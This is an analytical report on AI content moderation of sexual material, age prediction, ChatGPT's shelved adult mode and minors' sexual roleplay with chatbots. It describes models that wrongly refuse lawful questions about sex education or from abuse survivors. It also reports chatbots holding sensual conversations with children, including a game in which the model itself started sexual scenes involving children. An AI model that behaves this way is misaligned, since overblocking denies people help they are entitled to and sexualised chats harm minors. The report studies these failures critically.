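ChatGPT now shows a warning when someone tries to find abusive material. According to Newsroom America, the warning interrupts the attempt, explains the consequences and tells the person where to get help. OpenAI removes the flagged conversation and suspends access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, though specialist support stays available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions and eventually to a closed account or a report to the authorities.

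This appears more lenient than OpenAI's September 2025 policy, which was to report requests as well as uploads and ban the accounts immediately. The two policies may cover different conduct, with warnings for people who look for material and immediate bans for people who upload it or try to make it. If they overlap, OpenAI has decided to give some people a second chance.

There is a case for warning users and offering them help before banning them. Many of the people Insoll and colleagues surveyed had feared that viewing abuse material might lead them to commit abuse. Someone with that fear might accept help, whereas an unexplained ban may just send them to another service. But someone who is already abusing a child would learn from the warning that the company has noticed, and would have a day to delete evidence. OpenAI therefore needs to distinguish signs of actual abuse from a first search,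 and report those signs without waiting for a second violation.

OpenAI consulted the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, Caoilte Ó Ciardha and Joel Scanlan, among others, on the warnings. Scanlan, of the University of Tasmania, had evaluated the best-known trial of deterrent messages, in which Pornhub's British site showed a warning, and a chatbot offering help, to visitors who typed terms linked to child abuse. He and his colleagues found that searches for abuse material fell during the trial, and that most people who saw the warning once did not search for such material again in the same session.

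That is good evidence that warnings interrupt searches on the site that shows them, but weaker evidence that they prevent abuse, because some people may have continued elsewhere and the trial had no randomly chosen comparison group. ChatGPT's warning also differs because it comes with a suspension. OpenAI could test the combination by randomly varying the wording of the warning and the length of the suspension after a first attempt, then comparing how many people try again.

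### How well models apply written rules

CSAM classifiers are built to detect one kind of material. Most rules on sexual content have exceptions that make them harder to apply, so companies increasingly give a general model the written policy and use it to judge whether content breaks the rules.

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested this on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers labelled every post under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements. The team then compared several models with Bluesky's own moderation, which combines automated labels with human moderators.

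The table shows precision and recall on 1,000 randomly chosen posts. The last column gives the share of posts wrongly flagged in a separate set of 1,000 from verified organisations such as news outlets, universities and charities. The researchers found nothing harmful in that set.

| System | Precision | Recall | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0% |
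| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0% |
| Llama 4 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard, Bluesky's policy | 0.16 | 0.50 | 4.5% |
| Llama Guard, its own categories | 0.09 | 0.42 | 15.3% |

Only about 27 of the random posts broke the rules. Gemini 3.5 found roughly 18 of them and wrongly flagged about 15 other posts, while Bluesky's system found about three and wrongly flagged none. With so few violations, a handful of posts could change these figures noticeably. The figures also cover every kind of harm in the policy, including threats and self-harm as well as sexual material.

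Llama Guard, which Meta built for safety, did worse than Llama 4, the general model it is based on. This may be partly because Meta designed Llama Guard to check conversations with chatbots, not posts on a social network. But giving it Bluesky's policy closed only part of the gap, which suggests that training a model on one fixed list of harms makes it harder to get the model to apply a different one.

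When Majumdar and colleagues gave models specific policy rules and exceptions in addition to the label names, the models flagged roughly half as many posts and made more accurate decisions. A company that wants fewer wrongful blocks can therefore start by writing down its exceptions, which takes little effort.

The models often classified the same post as sexual but gave it different labels. Bluesky has separate labels for pornography, sexual content, nudity and "figurative" material, which covers artwork. The open-weight model Qwen 3.5 often applied the pornography label where another, Gemma 4, applied a milder one. Two of the researchers preferred Gemma's label in 89% of cases where it was "sexual", but in only 62% where it was "figurative". The two researchers often disagreed with each other about these cases, so some posts may have no clearly correct label. The choice of label matters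 if a service allows suggestive pictures but bans pornography.

Majumdar and colleagues judged each post alone. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on whole conversations, which averaged about 13 turns and covered ten subject areas, including sexual content. A model received a conversation and a policy written for it, and had to list every rule the conversation broke. At the easiest level, the rules were independent of one another. The middle level added exceptions and conditions. The hardest level expressed the rules using an invented system of concepts, so a model could not rely on what it had learned in training.

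The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model listed exactly the right rules. The gpt-oss-safeguard models have open weights, and OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them for classifying content against a supplied policy.

| Model | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
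| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These scores understate how accurately the models judge individual rules, because one mistake made the whole answer wrong. A policy at the easiest level had about 16 rules. If a model judged each rule correctly 96% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all 16 right in about 52% of cases. With the 29 rules of the middle level, the same accuracy would produce a perfect answer in about 31%. GPT-5.5's fall from 54% to 35% may therefore reflect longer policies as much as difficulty with exceptions. Policy length can't explain the scores at the hardest level, since 96% accuracy on 33 rules would still produce a perfect answer in about 26% of cases.

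The benchmark also has errors. Language models wrote its conversations and policies and decided which rules each conversation broke. Human experts agreed with the models more than 90% of the time on the samples they checked, so some of the benchmark's answers may be wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since the test.

A moderation system often only has to decide whether to block something, so it rarely needs a perfect list of violations. A model that finds four of the five broken rules will still block the material. Missing an exception is a bigger worry, because it can lead the system to treat lawful material as a violation.

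Zhang and colleagues found that a common mistake with independent rules was to react to a word or phrase without checking who said it or whether the speaker agreed with it. GPT-5.5, for example, sometimes treated a statement as the chatbot's own view when the chatbot had quoted or denied it. A model that makes this mistake may block a survivor who quotes her abuser. When rules had exceptions, models often applied one because a single phrase suggested it, although other details showed that it didn't apply. Such a model may let through a pornographic story because the user called it educational.

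Smaller models did much better when they judged one rule at a time with the relevant exceptions supplied. This takes more computation because the model must reread the conversation for each rule, but a company could reserve the method for cases where a wrong decision would close someone's account.

### Lawful material blocked by mistake

The checks described above are most likely to fail on lawful material that shares words or shapes with pornography or abuse. A leaflet on contraception names the same organs as a pornographic story. A parent asking whether a rash under a toddler's nappy needs a doctor uploads a picture of an undressed child. A life drawing of a nude may have much the same outline as a pornographic pose.

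Classifiers may also overrate the sexual content of writing about gay, bisexual and transgender people. Words such as "lesbian" are common both in ordinary writing and as labels on pornography sites. A classifier trained on too much text from those sites may give a teenager's coming-out story a higher sexual score than a similar story about a boy and a girl. Rodriguez and colleagues note that researchers have for years documented unequal treatment of demographic groups in both text moderation and image filtering.

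Survivors of child abuse are especially likely to be wrongly flagged, because their accounts may mention a child, a sexual act and an adult's excuses for it in one paragraph. For example, "He said all families did this" reports a belief that the writer rejects, but a model that doesn't separate the abuser's claim from the writer's own view may classify the sentence as an attempt to normalise abuse. The service may then treat the survivor as a suspect by issuing a warning and a 24-hour suspension.

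Measured error rates vary widely. Llama Guard's 15.3% is one of the clearest measurements, because verified organisations wrote the posts and the researchers found none of them harmful. *CompAgent* (Ghosh, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of checking images against written rules, using a test set of 1,260 safe and 777 unsafe images. The reported precision and recall imply that the filter Safe-CLIP wrongly flagged about 65% of the safe images. Claude Opus 4, working only from the written policy, wrongly flagged about 2% of the safe images but missed 78% of the unsafe ones.

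Neither study measures sexual material separately, so these rates can't show how often a sex-education question or a medical photograph gets blocked. A direct test would compare refusal rates for pairs of requests that differ in one respect, such as a kiss between two men and the same kiss between a man and a woman. Developers could run this test without producing anything illegal.

Ghosh and colleagues' own system did better by choosing tools to suit the policy, such as face-age estimation for rules about children. A second model then made the decision. The system reached an F1 score of 0.76 on the same images, compared with 0.59 for Safe-CLIP and 0.35 for Claude Opus 4, but it still missed 30% of the unsafe images. LlavaGuard, a model trained for image safety, scored 0.91 on the test set made for it but no more than 0.66 on this one, which is a good reason to distrust results from a developer's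 own test.

Developers accept some errors partly because a missed image of real abuse may leave a child in danger, whereas a wrong flag may take a reviewer only a few seconds to check. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a love scene between adults, because missing one does far less harm. OpenAI acknowledges that even the most advanced systems "aren't foolproof", and has people review what its classifiers flag.

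How much error is acceptable also depends on what happens after a flag. In the earlier example, the new classifier makes 420 wrong flags for every 100 right ones. Having a trained person look at about four lawful images for each abusive one is probably worth it. Closing four innocent people's accounts for each guilty one would not be, and reporting every flagged user to NCMEC would also waste investigators' time. A company can use a low cut-off for human review and a much higher one for automatic action.

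Companies also have a self-interested reason to block too much, since regulators can fine a service that lets illegal material through, while someone refused an answer about contraception will usually ask elsewhere. A right to appeal helps people who lose an account, but hardly anyone appeals a single refusal. Publishing the rate of wrongful refusals alongside the number of blocked requests would show the extent of overblocking.

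Survivors who disclose abuse need an appropriate reply as well as a system that doesn't block their message. A model that accepts the disclosure but responds with a paragraph about content policy still fails them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have jointly commissioned guidance from the Tech Coalition, an industry group, on how AI systems should respond when someone discloses childhood sexual exploitation or abuse.

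## Erotica for adults and protection of minors who use chatbots

A love scene between two consenting fictional adults has no victim, but a company may still want to keep it from a fifteen-year-old, or worry about an adult who is becoming dependent on the chatbot that writes it. Both concerns depend on who is reading, which the company usually can't tell.

### Reasons to allow it

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defends allowing erotica in ChatGPT mainly by appealing to adults' autonomy. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that he compared it with R-rated films, which cinemas show to adults but not to unaccompanied children. The comparison works well for a story that someone requests and reads once, but less well for a companion chatbot, because a film doesn't remember the user or answer at any hour.

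Some writers want chatbots to write erotica for creative reasons. In a post on OpenAI's community forum titled "The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No", a user asks the company to stop "sterilizing" art. The complaint has some basis, since OpenAI's Model Spec makes an exception for artistic contexts but gives no example of an explicit scene that qualifies. Either an adult mode or a clearer exception would help romance novelists.

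The argument from sexual health supports frank information more than erotica. Christiansen, Eriksson and Fagerström (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbots as Digital Adjuncts for Sexual Health Information*, note that clinics often neglect sexual problems after prostate cancer treatment, particularly among men who have sex with men. A chatbot can answer questions about these problems privately at any hour. The Spec already permits factual answers about sex, so these patients need a model that doesn't refuse their questions by mistake, rather than one that writes erotica.

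Pearson and Curtis (2025), in *Erotic AI Chatbots Offer Research Opportunities for the Behavioral Sciences*, suggest that people who explore their desires with a chatbot might understand those desires better and be more open with partners. They might also lose interest in finding a partner. Pearson and Curtis knew of no reliable research on how people used erotic chatbots or on the chatbots' effects.

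Adults who can't get erotica from ChatGPT can get it elsewhere. *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025) cites an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that adult AI platforms' share of a market OnlyFans used to dominate rose from 1.5% to 14.5% in a year. Some of these platforms probably have weaker safeguards than OpenAI would.

### Reasons to refuse it

The entrepreneur Mark Cuban predicted that parents would not trust OpenAI's age checks, and that parents and schools would block ChatGPT if there was any chance of children reaching explicit material (Fortune, 2025). He did not object to adults reading erotica, and worried more about children forming emotional relationships with a chatbot without their parents' knowledge.

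Steven Adler led product safety at OpenAI in 2021. In a New York Times essay, which the Indian newspaper DT Next republished as *Moral hazard*, he recalls a customer whose text adventure game used OpenAI's models. Many of the stories turned sexual, and some involved children or violent abductions. Users started some of these scenes, but the model started others. One analysis classed more than 30% of players' conversations as "explicitly lewd".

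OpenAI then banned erotic uses of its models. Adler writes that the staff feared volatile sexual exchanges could harm people with mental health problems who had become intensely attached to a chatbot, and that they had no tools to manage that risk. Erotica itself wasn't the problem, according to Adler. Adler wants OpenAI to publish regular figures on users' mental health before asking anyone to trust that it can now manage the risk.

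Users can become dependent even on chatbots that don't produce erotica. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in 2025, users protested that they had lost friends and romantic partners, and nearly 6,000 people signed a petition to keep it. These attachments had formed while OpenAI still restricted explicit scenes. Sexual conversations might well strengthen such attachments, but a company that bans sexual conversations and changes nothing else will still have dependent users.

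*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) analyses accounts by people who felt addicted to chatbots. Some valued being able to generate exactly the sexual content they wanted, including content they feared others would condemn. The study treats compulsive sexual use as possible with any kind of chatbot, rather than as a separate addiction. The accounts come from people who thought they had a problem, so they can't show how many users of erotic chatbots develop one.

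The 2021 game also shows how erotica can turn into abuse. A model that writes explicit scenes has to detect every sign that a character is a child or has stopped consenting, and a small mistake can produce a scene of abuse. The risk is lower for a model that avoids all explicit scenes, because a small mistake usually produces a love scene that is a little too detailed.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

In a post on X on 14 October 2025, Altman announced the return of erotica. Butts's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT will soon allow ‘erotica’ for adults in major policy shift* quotes his promise that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults" from December. The post surprised OpenAI's staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Hours earlier, the company had introduced a council of experts to advise it on wellbeing.

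OpenAI's planned adult mode covered text only. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that a spokesperson described the result as smut rather than pornography. This limit would have prevented adult mode from producing sexual deepfakes, but it would not have addressed users' dependence on the chatbot, which develops mostly through conversation.

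In January 2026 all eight members of the council opposed the plan. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways to get access. One member, referring to people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead.

Some OpenAI employees also warned of compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content and less time for real relationships, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by The Decoder. TechRadar's *Sam Altman claims ChatGPT's adult mode will be able to safely relax* covers the disputed departure of Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy and had raised concerns about adult mode. OpenAI denies that the departure was connected to those concerns.

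OpenAI delayed the launch of adult mode from December 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again, saying it had higher priorities. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes the technical problems behind the decision. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it hard to reverse this reliably. When they trained the models on data that included sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out.

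Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". OpenAI said it would first do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment. Such research could help settle the dispute about dependence, especially if it compared similar adults with and without access to erotica over several months.

In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that adult mode still had no launch date. By early December no launch had been reported, and OpenAI's help page on age prediction, updated in November, did not mention an erotica option.

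### Guessing an age and checking one

Age prediction uses a user's behaviour to estimate whether they are a minor. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists some of the signals: the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, what times of day it is active, and patterns of use over time. The help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics a user talks about. If the estimate is uncertain, the system applies the protections for minors.

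Age verification checks a face or a document. An adult whom ChatGPT has mistaken for a minor can verify their age through Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, a government ID or, in some countries, both. Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days and passes OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate.

Age prediction requires nothing extra from most users, but the company must analyse everyone's behaviour. It also misclassifies adults with unusual habits as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who ended up in the version for teenagers and resented having to provide more personal details to leave it. According to Biometric Update, Altman has called ID checks "a privacy compromise for adults", but one worth making. The compromise is greater for erotica than for most services, because a leak could connect someone's name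 with their interest in it.

Verification also leaves a gap, because OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once an adult has verified it. If a father verifies his account and his daughter then uses it on the family tablet, OpenAI will no longer check for signs that the user is a child.

### What a cut-off does to minors and adults

At one point, OpenAI's system reportedly misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With around 100 million teenagers using ChatGPT each week, that would be about 12 million. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. The Next Web reports that the system could misclassify about 10% of all users, not just minors.

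Neither figure is enough to judge the system, because it can mistake minors for adults or adults for minors, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Suppose a service has 90,000 adult users and 10,000 minors. Its software scores each account from 0 to 100 on how likely the user is to be an adult, and the company sets the minimum score for access to erotica. The 12% in the table is the reported figure, and the other error rates are invented.

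| | Lenient cut-off | Strict cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Minors let in | 1,200 (12%) | 200 (2%) |
| Adults locked out | 4,500 (5%) | 22,500 (25%) |
| Adults as a share of everyone locked out | 34% | 70% |

The strict cut-off keeps out 1,000 more minors but also 18,000 more adults. Most users of the version for teenagers would then be adults.

Verification reduces the number of adults who are locked out. If four in five of the 22,500 adults prove their age, 4,500 remain locked out, the same number as under the lenient cut-off before anyone verifies. But the other 18,000 have to show their face or ID to another company.

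A service could also use age prediction to decide who gets the ordinary protections for teenagers, and require age verification from everyone who wants erotica. Prediction errors would never give a minor access to erotica, although a borrowed account still might. Altman's promise of erotica for "verified adults" sounded like this, but The Next Web reports that OpenAI's approach relied on prediction instead of firm identity checks.

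A single error rate for all minors also doesn't show how old the wrongly admitted users are. Letting in 1,200 users who are a month short of eighteen would be much less serious than letting in 1,200 twelve-year-olds. A company could give parents more information by publishing its error rate for each year of age.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI's Under-18 Principles of December 2025 already required the model to avoid romantic and sexual roleplay with teenagers. On 18 August 2026 the company built these rules into a separate version of ChatGPT, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Users are moved to this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18.

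OpenAI's rules now go beyond roleplay. With teenagers, the model should avoid romantic wording altogether, do nothing to make them emotionally dependent on it, and never suggest that it is conscious or can feel. This addresses Cuban's worry more directly than a ban on explicit content does, since a chatbot can tell a lonely fourteen-year-old that it misses him without writing anything sexual. Parents can link their accounts to a teenager's and manage some settings, but they can't read the conversations. This privacy matters to teenagers who want to ask about contraception or about an adult who is making them uncomfortable.

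In October, the child-safety group Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" after early testing found failures in five areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also reports that promised safeguards were not working. Accurate age prediction does little to protect teenagers if the teen version's safeguards fail.

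OpenAI has started to publish tests of how its models handle sensitive requests, including sexual ones, from under-18s. Outside testers are still needed, because a company chooses which of its own tests to run.

### What other companies allow

xAI is the most permissive of the large developers. In 2025 it gave Grok a set of companion characters, including Ani, a highly sexualised anime persona. TechSpot contrasts ChatGPT's restrictions with Grok's "Spicy" mode.

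Anthropic prohibits explicit sexual content even for adults. Google's December 2024 policy on generative AI bars content made for pornography or sexual gratification but allows exceptions for education, documentary, science and art. A ban for all ages has the practical advantage that misjudging whether a user is an adult doesn't change their access to erotica.

Meta changed how its chatbots behaved after the 2025 reports of sexual conversations in actors' voices.

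Companion apps, which offer characters to talk to as friends or partners, have different rules on sexual content. JanitorAI admits only adults and permits sexual content about adult characters. Character.AI bans pornography, but romance is a large part of its appeal. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) found that most of the popular character descriptions it examined were openly intimate or hinted at intimacy, and only 5% described relationships that were not intimate. On such a service, a ban on explicit text still allows a lot of flirtation that parents might not want a twelve-year-old to take part in.

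### Minors in sexual roleplay

In August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta document allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children (*Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, Dawn, 2025). US senator Josh Hawley wrote in a letter to Meta that the company had confirmed the reports and had withdrawn the rules only after they became public (Hawley, 2025).

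This failure was unusual because Meta's written rules were wrong. Better classifiers would not have helped, since a system that enforced the rules perfectly would have let these conversations through. Age prediction would not have helped either, because the rules permitted the conversations even with users known to be children. Outsiders can spot such a mistake only if a company publishes its rules or somebody leaks them.

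Character.AI banned sexual conversations, but ParentsTogether Action researchers who posed as children found that its chatbots still had them. In November 2025, the company stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18. This removes the risk for minors it can identify, but a child who gives a false age may still get access.

The best evidence on what children type to chatbots comes from *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026). Its 3,363 participants used a parental monitoring app with an optional keyboard that recorded what they typed into AI apps between January and September 2025. The researchers checked a language model's judgements against their own, then used it to sort the messages into themes. The unit of analysis was an "app-day", meaning everything one child typed into one app on one day.

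Sexual roleplay appeared on 15% of app-days and among 16% of the children. It was more common among younger users, appearing on 11% to 19% of app-days in the age groups below 12. At 16 and 17, the figures for sexual and romantic roleplay ranged from 2% to 8%. Days with sexual roleplay involved far more typing than most other days, and many included violence.

These figures are alarming, but they may not hold for all American children, because the study included only those who had used an AI app. Some recorded ages are plainly wrong, since eight participants were listed as one-year-olds, and older siblings or parents may have used some of the devices. Homework could also explain part of the difference between age groups. A sixteen-year-old who uses ChatGPT for school every day adds many app-days without roleplay, which lowers the percentage for that age even if the amount of roleplay stays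 the same.

Maheux and colleagues think their figures may be too low for children in general, because parents who pay for monitoring probably supervise more closely. The figures could also be too high, if parents buy monitoring because a child has already worried them. Some of the researchers work for Aura, which sells the app and benefits commercially from evidence of risky behaviour.

The keyboard recorded only the children's side, so the study can't show whether the child or the chatbot introduced sex. If chatbots start these scenes, developers can fix much of the problem by changing how characters behave, but if children ask for them, a service also has to recognise the request and the child's age.

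The study's categories also show why a simple block on sexual words would be a mistake. Maheux and colleagues counted factual requests separately from roleplay, and their examples of factual requests include both a request for a nude picture, which a service for teenagers should refuse, and the question "What is a condom?", which it should answer.

### Courts, legislators and app stores

Companies can no longer decide all this by themselves. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into how chatbots interact with minors. In August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. A New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it is too early to know how companies will respond.

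Apple gives companion apps designed for romance or sex an 18+ rating. Parents can use the rating to block a whole class of apps on a child's phone without knowing each one by name. The rating has no effect when a child opens the same service in a browser.
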